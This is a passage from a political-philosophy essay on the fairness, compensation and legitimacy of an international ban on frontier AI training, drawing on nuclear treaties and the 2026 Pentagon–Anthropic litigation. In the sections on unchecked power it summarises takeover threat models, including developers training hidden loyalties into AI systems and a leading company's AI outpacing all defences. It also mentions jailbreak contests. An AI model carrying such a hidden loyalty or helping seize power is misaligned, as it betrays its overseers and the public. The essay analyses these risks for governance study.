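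Most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 191 members still gain from it, because they fear their neighbours' bombs as well as those of the great powers. Brazil and Argentina both had secretive nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and each is safer because the other stopped. Both can fairly complain about the five recognised nuclear powers, but that is not a good reason for either to build a bomb.

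### How the draft AI agreement treats members and outsiders

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids the worst inequality of the nuclear treaty, because the United States and China would have to stop training above the limit along with everyone else. As the first members of the Executive Council, they would also fund the coalition's regular budget. The United States would give up its technological lead, arguably a bigger sacrifice than any other country would make.

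However, the draft also has a cutoff like the 1967 date. It would leave existing models in use but ban new ones above the limit, so a country that came late to AI could adapt some of the old models but not build its own. The two founders would decide when conditions were safe enough to let it do so.

Other inequalities are less visible. Military and intelligence data centres could face lighter physical inspection than commercial ones, which would mostly help countries with large armed forces. Scher and colleagues admit that members might see this as unfair. Selling chip-making machines, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval, so either founder could stop another member from building a chip industry.

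Members would treat outsiders much more harshly. They would deny them AI chips and would need permission to sell them any other chips made by a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which include the processors in ordinary phones. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries or using AI models online. Their reason for denying outsiders AI hardware is "the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

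That is a good reason to withhold chips that could train a dangerous model, but a poor reason to stop a clinic from using an old model over the internet, since inspectors would already be watching the computers that run it. Cutting off the clinic would work mainly as pressure on its government to join, and in a dictatorship it would hurt patients who have no say in what their government signs.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would refuse to join if it understood the danger. This leaves little room for a government that has studied the evidence and disagrees. But a government outside the ban could at least end its exclusion by accepting the same limits as the members, whereas India could join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only by giving up weapons that five members may keep.

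Suppliers may not apply such rules evenly either. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporting countries agreed to restrict nuclear trade with states outside the system. In 2008 they exempted India at American urging, but they have never exempted Pakistan. A ban on AI chips for non-members could likewise be waived for an outsider that one of the founders wanted as an ally.

### China's objection to exclusive groupings

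In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of an American-led initiative called Pax Silica. They agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a joint task amid competition with China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). India and Israel joined this agreement, although they are two of the nuclear-armed states that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

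When a Bloomberg reporter asked about the pact on 16 November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and that there should be no "exclusive groupings" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026).

On the same day, the American Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would end up in China. The requirement covered Singapore even though it had signed the declaration. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the requirement economic coercion and an attempt to apply American law abroad.

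China's complaint against these measures is strong, even though China has an obvious interest in making it. The United States and its partners have not agreed to stop building more capable AI, and China could not get the chips by promising to stop. Such measures help one side in the race, whatever else they do. But under the draft agreement, the countries that withheld chips would also keep to the same limits.

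But the principle behind the complaint also counts against the draft. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, objects to making participation in AI governance "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". In June, Mao had said that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). A council of only the United States and China would violate that principle. Given what it did in 1992, the Chinese government might not still object if it were offered one of the two seats.

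### Leading companies and lost investment

A technological lead usually shrinks as rivals copy it or find something better. Under a ten-year freeze, a company with the best model could keep its lead throughout, because its rivals could not lawfully train a better one. The draft agreement would also let the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. The resulting scarcity would raise the value of chips that companies already owned, and the largest companies own the most.

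Still, a freeze would not always favor the leaders. A company that has borrowed heavily to build its next model may lose more than a smaller one, and rivals could still compete on price or on products built around existing models. Governments could also make the leader offer its best model to competitors on equal terms, which would spread the benefit without requiring anyone to train a new model.

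Iceland's fishing quotas show how a justified limit can turn into a lasting privilege. In 1984 the government gave boats free quotas based on their catches over the previous three years. Later entrants had to buy or rent quotas from the original holders. Two fishermen convicted of fishing without quotas complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. In 2007 the committee accepted that Iceland could limit fishing to protect the stock, and that past catches might be a reasonable basis for allocating quotas at first. But it found that making the original holders' privilege permanent was discriminatory.

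Developers would also want compensation. Scher and colleagues mention the Takings Clause of the American constitution, which lets the government seize private property for public use if it pays the owner. Their draft would let owners keep their chips, subject to inspection, so in most cases the government would not seize any property. American courts seldom require payment when a law merely stops a harmful use. Peter Mugler had built a brewery in Kansas before the state banned alcohol, and the ban cut the building's value from $10,000 to about $2,500. In 1887 the Supreme Court held that Kansas did not have to compensate him.

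The moral case for repaying investors is weak for a similar reason. Heads of AI companies have publicly warned that the technology might cause a catastrophe, so anyone who invested after hearing this had reason to expect that governments might step in. A promise to cover all losses would encourage people to put more money into dangerous projects. Someone who bought twenty chips to study proteins had no such warning and has a much better claim to repayment.

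### Whether a company can be wronged

So far, "the company" has been shorthand for whoever bears the loss. Peter French, however, argued in 1979 that a corporation can itself be a moral person, because it has procedures for forming intentions that belong to no single member. Christian List and Philip Pettit agree in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organized group can act and bear responsibility, but they think it should have only the rights that serve the interests of individual people.

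Suppose a government closes an AI developer, pays its shareholders in full, finds its staff equally good jobs and moves its users to a service they like just as much. If the company had a claim of its own, it would still be owed something, but it is hard to say what. The staff may miss working together, but that loss is theirs rather than the company's, and a government could try to compensate them for it.

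If this is right, then treating two companies unequally is unfair only to the extent that it is unfair to people. A pension fund that owns shares in both loses little when one gains at the other's expense, while an engineer whose savings are all in the weaker company may lose a lot. Companies still need legal rights, such as the right to a hearing before a regulator closes them, because thousands of shareholders and employees cannot each argue their own case.

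### Researchers' freedom of inquiry

Money would not fully compensate scientists for the limits on their work. Under the draft, members must not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. The United States and China could place their own auditors in some organizations, and researchers who came across a forbidden method by accident would have to report it. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here.

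In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified material and interviews. The American government got a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing his article, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Morland hadn't stolen anything or threatened anyone, but the government argued that what he had learned would help other people do harm.

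Freedom of inquiry has never covered dangerous experiments on people who have not agreed to them, so it does not protect a training run that might produce a superintelligence. A proof harms no one until somebody uses it, so a ban on publishing or teaching it needs a much better justification. Banning research also hurts the public, because research helps people find out whether the danger is as great as they feared. A ban that stopped this research might last long after it was needed.

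Governments can at least avoid ruining the people they restrict. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Its main purpose was to stop them from selling their skills, but it also treated them better than a ban alone would have. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for using incentives alongside penalties.

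### Fair play

H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people carry on a joint enterprise under rules that limit their freedom, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to the same obedience from those who have benefited from their restraint. For example, villagers who take turns repairing a dyke can object when a neighbour whose fields it keeps dry refuses his turn. In 1964 John Rawls developed this principle into a duty of fair play, which applies only if the scheme is just and the person has accepted its benefits and intends to keep accepting them.

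Nozick objected that people cannot obligate others by giving them benefits they did not ask for. In his example, neighbours set up a public address system and each take one day a year to entertain the rest. Nozick held that someone who has enjoyed listening from his window does not have to give up a day when his turn comes. The philosopher George Klosko replied that some goods are different because everyone needs them whatever else they want. Protection from attack is one such good, and nobody living in the protected area can decline it. Survival would be another good that everyone needs.

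Fair play has different implications for the two treaties. The five nuclear powers keep their own weapons, so they cannot demand that India give up its bombs in return for a sacrifice they have not made. They need another argument, such as the danger of nuclear war. Brazil and Argentina can make the demand of each other. Under the draft AI agreement, the United States and China could make it of everyone, as long as they actually stopped. This reciprocity resembles Hobbes's second law of nature, under which people must give up only as much liberty as others do.

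The principle has less force against a state that sincerely thinks superintelligence is safe, because that state does not believe it benefits from the others' restraint. Rawls's requirement that the scheme be just raises another problem. If two governments make the rules for everyone, the other members can say that the scheme is unjust and that they owe it less than full obedience.

### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

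Nozick proposed a different principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines an epileptic whom others forbid to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel, though he might also have driven all his life without hurting anyone. Nozick thinks others may stop him for their own safety but must compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by paying towards taxis. He argues that they may have a right to stop him only if they compensate him. This is his reply to the objection that they either have a right to stop him and owe him nothing, or have no such right and should leave him alone.

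The principle has two relevant limits. It covers only activities that people generally do and that are important in their lives, such as driving, so nobody has to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on strangers. It also requires compensation only for losses that leave a person worse off than others in ordinary life, so it would not give a rich founder the further fortune he had hoped to make.

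Building a superintelligence falls outside the principle, since nobody has done it and it is more like the roulette than the drive to work. But the draft agreement would also stop ordinary activities in case they led to something worse. A hospital barred from training a harmless diagnostic model and the mathematician would both be in the epileptic's position, and the people made safer by the ban would owe them something.

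### Two developers at the same limit

Suppose governments ban new training above 10²⁴ operations for ten years. One company, Lead, already sells a model trained with 10²⁵. It earns an extra $5 billion a year because its model is the best, and without the ban rivals would have caught up in two years. The ban raises its extra profit from $10 billion to $50 billion. Lead also has to write off $15 billion it spent on a bigger model. A second company, Trail, has spent $10 billion on a model to match Lead's, and can recover $6 billion by renting out its chips for lawful uses.

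| Effect of the ban, in billions of dollars | Lead | Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Spending written off | −15 | −4 |
| Extra profit from keeping the best model | +40 | 0 |
| Total | +25 | −4 |

On Hart's version of fair play, each company owes the other the same restraint, and once both stop, neither owes the other anything more. Rawls's requirement that the scheme be just allows Trail to ask for more, because Lead is making money from Trail's obedience. Lead could pay $4 billion to cover Trail's loss, or $14.5 billion to leave each company $10.5 billion ahead, and the principle does not determine which. It is also unclear whether the money should go to Trail, since Lead's extra profit comes from customers who would have paid less if Trail had been allowed to compete.

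On Nozick's principle, Lead owes Trail only its share of whatever the public protected by the ban owes. If Trail's planned model was dangerous, nobody owes Trail anything. If the model was probably harmless and the limit covered it only as a precaution, the public owes something to the people whom the ban leaves badly off, such as employees who lose their jobs, but doesn't owe shareholders the profits they had expected. Nobody owes Lead anything, since the ban leaves it better off.

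Both principles permit the governments to stop both companies. They differ on who should pay, and a government that followed both principles might tax Lead's extra profit and spend some of it on Trail's former staff.

### Does unfairness make restraint wrong?

Those who object to enforcing unfair restraints, even to prevent a disaster, can argue that an unfair rule is seldom the only one available. If a fairer rule would prevent the same disaster, there is no good excuse for imposing the unfair one. They can also argue that promises to correct the unfairness later are unreliable. The non-nuclear states agreed decades ago to forgo the bomb, in return for a promise of disarmament, and the nuclear states still have their weapons. Once a weak state has accepted inspectors and given up its chips, it has lost most of its power to demand better terms, so refusing to join until the terms improve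 may be its only chance of getting them.

The opposite view is that a ban is justified because it protects people in danger, who are not to blame for its unfairness. If police stop only black drunk drivers, they seriously wrong those drivers, but the drivers do not gain a right to drive drunk. The remedy is to stop white drunk drivers too. Likewise, if a treaty restraining AI laboratories gives Kenya no seat on its council, a reckless laboratory still has no right to endanger a child in Nairobi.

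A justified restraint can also create a duty to compensate the people it burdens. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but he should pay the owner for the furniture.

The second view is more convincing for a developer who really is endangering other people. Such a developer may be stopped even on unfair terms, and whoever gains from the unfairness owes the developer the difference between those terms and fair ones. This does not extend to people who endanger nobody, such as the hospital and the mathematician. They bear a burden for other people's safety, and compensating them is part of what makes the restraint permissible, as it is for Nozick's driver.

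Unfairness makes restraint wrong when the enforcer exempts itself. A government that bombed a rival's laboratory and kept its own running could not claim that force was its only way to reduce the danger, because it could also have closed its own laboratory. People elsewhere might still be a little safer with one reckless project than with two, but the government would be using their safety to justify winning the race to develop AI.

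The promises made to weaker states remain a problem, because nobody can force governments to keep their promises to each other. The founders of an AI agreement could reduce this problem by meeting their obligations early. They could give other members access to chips and existing models on the day the limits took effect, put money for displaced researchers into a fund that neither founder controlled, and set a date on which their special votes would lapse unless the other members renewed them.

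## Whether enforcement or its absence leaves more unchecked power

Governments powerful enough to stop superintelligence could break their promises to everyone else, but so could a company that built it. Nobody elects the officials of an international agency or the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Which group would hold more unchecked power depends on what each could do with its power and whether other people could take it away.

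### Who would control superintelligence

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their draft agreement, because it centralizes AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers. But they argue that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. A private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it. An agreement would give governments time to set up better institutions before superintelligence is built.

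Scher and colleagues offer no calculation for that number. They also think developers are not on course to make a superintelligence do what anyone wants, and if they are right, those ten people would control nothing and the number would not matter. The argument is most persuasive to people who are more optimistic about the technical problem, because even a government that felt sure it could control superintelligence would have to worry about who gave the orders.

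Counting how many people would hold power is also a poor way to compare the two dangers, since two presidents could control the agreement's council. But the presidents would have no superintelligence and would depend on inspectors, customs officers and soldiers, who can leak information or refuse orders, while someone with an obedient superintelligence might not need anyone's help.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later adopted. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Because a president could do some of this as easily as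 a chief executive, taking AI out of private hands would not remove the danger.

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence explains how one company might get that far ahead. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. No other AI might then be able to defend people against the leading company's AI, so the police and the army would have to rely on that company's own systems for protection. Keeping several companies level would prevent this, but the post points out that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. A halt that bound every company would avoid this tradeoff, because none could pull ahead.

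Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that companies also have unaccountable power today, applying Pettit's theory to advertising and social media. For example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring has to hide his browsing so that advertisements do not reveal the secret to his partner. He changes his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him. Executives can also influence elections in countries where they do not live, and they change their products faster than regulators can write rules. Hamilton concludes that leaving regulation to separate nations lets multinational companies act with impunity.

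This overstates how weak some governments are, since the European Union can fine AI companies and the American government took Anthropic's models offline in 2026. But it fairly describes small countries. A voter in Kenya has no more control over a company in California than she would over a council run from Washington and Beijing.

### Caplan on lasting totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan gives the main reason to fear the council more. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century softened mainly because their leaders changed. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors relaxed the terror, partly because they could see that freer countries were richer. The leaders of a world government would have no freer neighbours to envy or fear, and new technology might help them choose successors who would not waver.

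Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and at 0.1 per cent if it did not fall. He therefore warned against centralizing power as a way to prevent other disasters.

The draft agreement would leave nearly two hundred states in place, so the 25 per cent does not apply to it directly. A developer that used superintelligence to disarm every government would become the world's only power, which is the condition Caplan feared. His argument favours whichever course is less likely to produce that outcome. Suppose enforcement had a 10 per cent chance of producing a single world government and an unrestrained race had a 30 per cent chance, with the number of countries otherwise unchanged. On Caplan's figures,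 the risk of lasting totalitarianism would be about 2.6 per cent with enforcement and 7.6 per cent without it. Swapping the 10 and the 30 would reverse the result, and nobody has good evidence for either number.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute gives some evidence of how an existing government uses its power over a developer. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to let it use Claude, the company's AI model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

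On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers who might sabotage or spy on its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

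Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said the president and the people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". According to Lawfare, the government had publicly used these powers only once before, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

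The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after the two public announcements. He complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and warned that it might disable Claude during a war. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contradict, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the same official emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin accepted that the department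 could choose any supplier it liked, but held that it could not forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had ample support for its decision. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and a disagreement over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

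The wording of the two statutes explains part of the conflict, since the one before Lin covers sabotage by "an adversary" and the one before Katsas covers sabotage by "any person". But the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted, which the wording doesn't explain. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the ruling in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May.

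Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the government. He agrees that courts should review such decisions, but thinks a company supplying critical military software should not keep control over lawful uses of it.

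On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. The court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

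### Power to punish and power to stop

The dispute shows how much damage officials can do to a developer before any court hears its case. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue that year if the measures stood. Lin suspended the measures before her within four weeks, but in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed one company's finances against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict.

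The dispute is weaker evidence about enforced restraint, because the government wanted fewer limits on AI and the designation did not require Anthropic to stop training models. On 7 April the company announced a new model, Mythos, and federal agencies were soon discussing how to use it. The export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline is much stronger evidence about whether a government can stop a developer.

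Hegseth was right that executives should not decide how an elected government fights. But Anthropic could only decline to sell, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers. If one company's AI were far better than the rest, its refusal would come much closer to the veto he described. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a government with AI that would carry out any lawful order would depend less on people who might refuse. Congress could settle the matter with a law on autonomous weapons and surveillance, which would be better than leaving it to a contract negotiation.

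### Safeguards on an enforcer

Congress had tried to keep the Pentagon's power narrow. The law concerns purchases for a small set of highly sensitive systems and is "not a sanctions authority", according to an analysis in Just Security. Hegseth nevertheless used it to threaten all of Anthropic's trade with military contractors. A narrow mandate restrains officials only if somebody else can hold them to it, which is easier when the limit is measurable. Officials would struggle to use a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations against a newspaper they disliked. The draft agreement's research ban is less precise. Scher and colleagues expect that it may eventually have to cover other approaches to building AI, which would leave the enforcers to decide how far their own power extended.

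Splitting control between the United States and China would stop either from using the agreement against the other, but it would not protect a third country such as Brazil if the two agreed to act against it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions a stronger version, proposed by other researchers, in which states hold keys to one another's AI hardware and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This suits a ban because it makes AI development hard to pursue and easy to stop. But if hospitals and power grids ran on the same hardware, every state with a key could blackmail the rest.

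Courts can protect people from an enforcer, but an international body may answer to no court. In 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence. The European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze in 2008 because the EU had given him no chance to defend himself. The court could not overturn the Security Council's own decision, but the next year the Council set up an ombudsperson to hear such complaints. The founders of an AI agreement could create a tribunal at the start, with power to see secret evidence and suspend orders quickly. But the Anthropic litigation suggests that even independent judges will hesitate if the enforcer cites national security in wartime.

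Outside evaluators can help only if they are allowed to publish what they find. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), publicly told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States still invaded Iraq less than two weeks later, but the public finding made its case for war harder to defend afterwards.

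Evaluators need the same right against developers, since a company that has built a secret loyalty into its AI will not disclose it. Evaluators would have to withhold methods that could help someone build a dangerous system. Neither the enforcer nor the developer should decide alone what to withhold, because each would be tempted to hide embarrassing findings too.

The power to remove officials can make them less independent as well as more accountable. José Bustani, the first head of the international agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, lost his post in April 2002 after the United States campaigned against him. An administrative tribunal ruled the next year that his dismissal was unlawful. It would be safer to give officials one long, non-renewable term and allow removal for proven misconduct, because a fixed term ends their power without rewarding obedience. Outsiders have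 no comparable way to remove the head of a private company, and in 2023 even OpenAI's own board failed to permanently remove its chief executive, Sam Altman.

All these safeguards depend on courts and governments that the enforcer cannot overpower. That is a good reason to leave armed force with the member states, as the draft agreement does, even though doing so makes enforcement slower and less certain.

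### Legitimacy without a world electorate

No world electorate exists to authorize an AI agency. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed standards for this situation in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They think state consent is too weak a test, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice. They also think requiring global democracy is too demanding, because nobody knows how to create it.

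Buchanan and Keohane instead require that an institution have the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also respect the most basic human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and keep to its own rules and stated goals. Outsiders must have enough reliable information to judge whether it meets these standards, and a chance to dispute whom it should answer to.

The IAEA does fairly well by these standards. A conference of all its members fills many of the 35 seats on its board, its inspectors work under agreements with the states they visit, and outsiders can check some of its findings against satellite images. Its main failing is that the recognized nuclear powers accept far less inspection than everyone else. The Security Council does worse. It can bind every member of the United Nations and authorize war, but its five permanent members can shield themselves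 and their allies.

An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would be easier to accept than one modeled on the Security Council, but less able to stop anyone. The IAEA has to turn to the Council when a state defies it. Copying only the IAEA, the more legitimate of the two, would leave open who acts after inspectors report a breach.

The draft agreement only partly meets these requirements. The United States could withdraw its consent, but China is not a democracy, and other democracies would join on terms that the two founders had set. The requirement for reliable information is harder to meet, because the ban on publishing AI research would leave outsiders with less of it. The council could reduce this problem by giving independent researchers from many countries access to the evidence. A company that built superintelligence would do worse on nearly every requirement, since no democracy other than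 its own would have consented to its power and outsiders would know only what it chose to tell them.

### When the limits should end

An enforcer with a permanent mandate is more dangerous than one whose mandate must be renewed. Scher and colleagues want the limits to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting the limits include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finke examines this question in a paper for a July 2026 workshop, assuming that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI.

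Finke surveys arms-control treaties on nuclear arsenals, missile defences, warships and biological weapons, along with the Paris climate agreement and the treaties protecting the ozone layer. None lists conditions under which it would end because its purpose had been achieved. Instead, they mainly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, whose limits lapsed two years later.

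Finke then grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. A good condition should track the real danger, leave governments some freedom to change their minds, and be easy to verify. The table gives the grades for these three qualities, in the order of importance that Finke assigns them. (Precedent comes fourth.)

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Preserves sovereignty | Easy to verify |
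|---|---|---|---|
| None set in advance | Medium | Low | High |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High |
| Progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions that members agree later | Not graded | High | Not graded |

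Interested parties could manipulate several of these. Someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause an AI incident on purpose, and companies would try hard to meet the letter of any test. A lack of incidents with weak systems would also be little evidence that stronger ones are safe. Progress in preparation tracks the danger best, but experts disagree on what would count as progress. Finke considers mathematical proofs that a system is safe, and contests in which paid testers try to make it produce harmful output. In one such effort, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of work. The developers then opened a public challenge, and several people succeeded within five days.

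Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to leave.

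An end date limits the enforcers, who must persuade the members to renew their power. But it also weakens restraint before that date. In the repeated game between two rivals, each holds back because a breach would end their cooperation in later years. If both know that the limit ends after the fifth year, neither has any later cooperation to lose by racing in that year. Each can foresee this, so the threat of losing cooperation no longer restrains them in the fourth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments seldom reason so strictly, but they could spend the last year stockpiling chips and hiring researchers. The chance of renewal helps, because nobody can be sure which year is the last.

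A right to leave likewise protects members from an abusive agency, but it also lets any member quit if it expects to win the AI race. The draft agreement's twelve-month wait before leaving would give other members more time to respond than Finke's four-month wait, but it would also hold a mistreated member for longer.

The rule for what happens when members disagree matters as much as the end date. Finke's plan ends the limit unless members agree to extend it, so a government that wants to race can end it by refusing, whereas the draft agreement continues the limit until both founders agree to lift it, so either can keep it in place after the danger has passed. Continuing too long would delay better medicine by years and leave the enforcers in power, but ending too early could kill everyone. For superintelligence, this favours a limit that continues by default.

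The members could keep the limit in force but have officials' terms, emergency powers and the founders' special votes expire unless a broad majority renewed them. If these lapsed, each government would have to enforce the limit on its own territory until the members agreed on new enforcers. Restraint would be weaker in the meantime, but nobody could keep power over the rest simply by blocking a decision to lift the limit.
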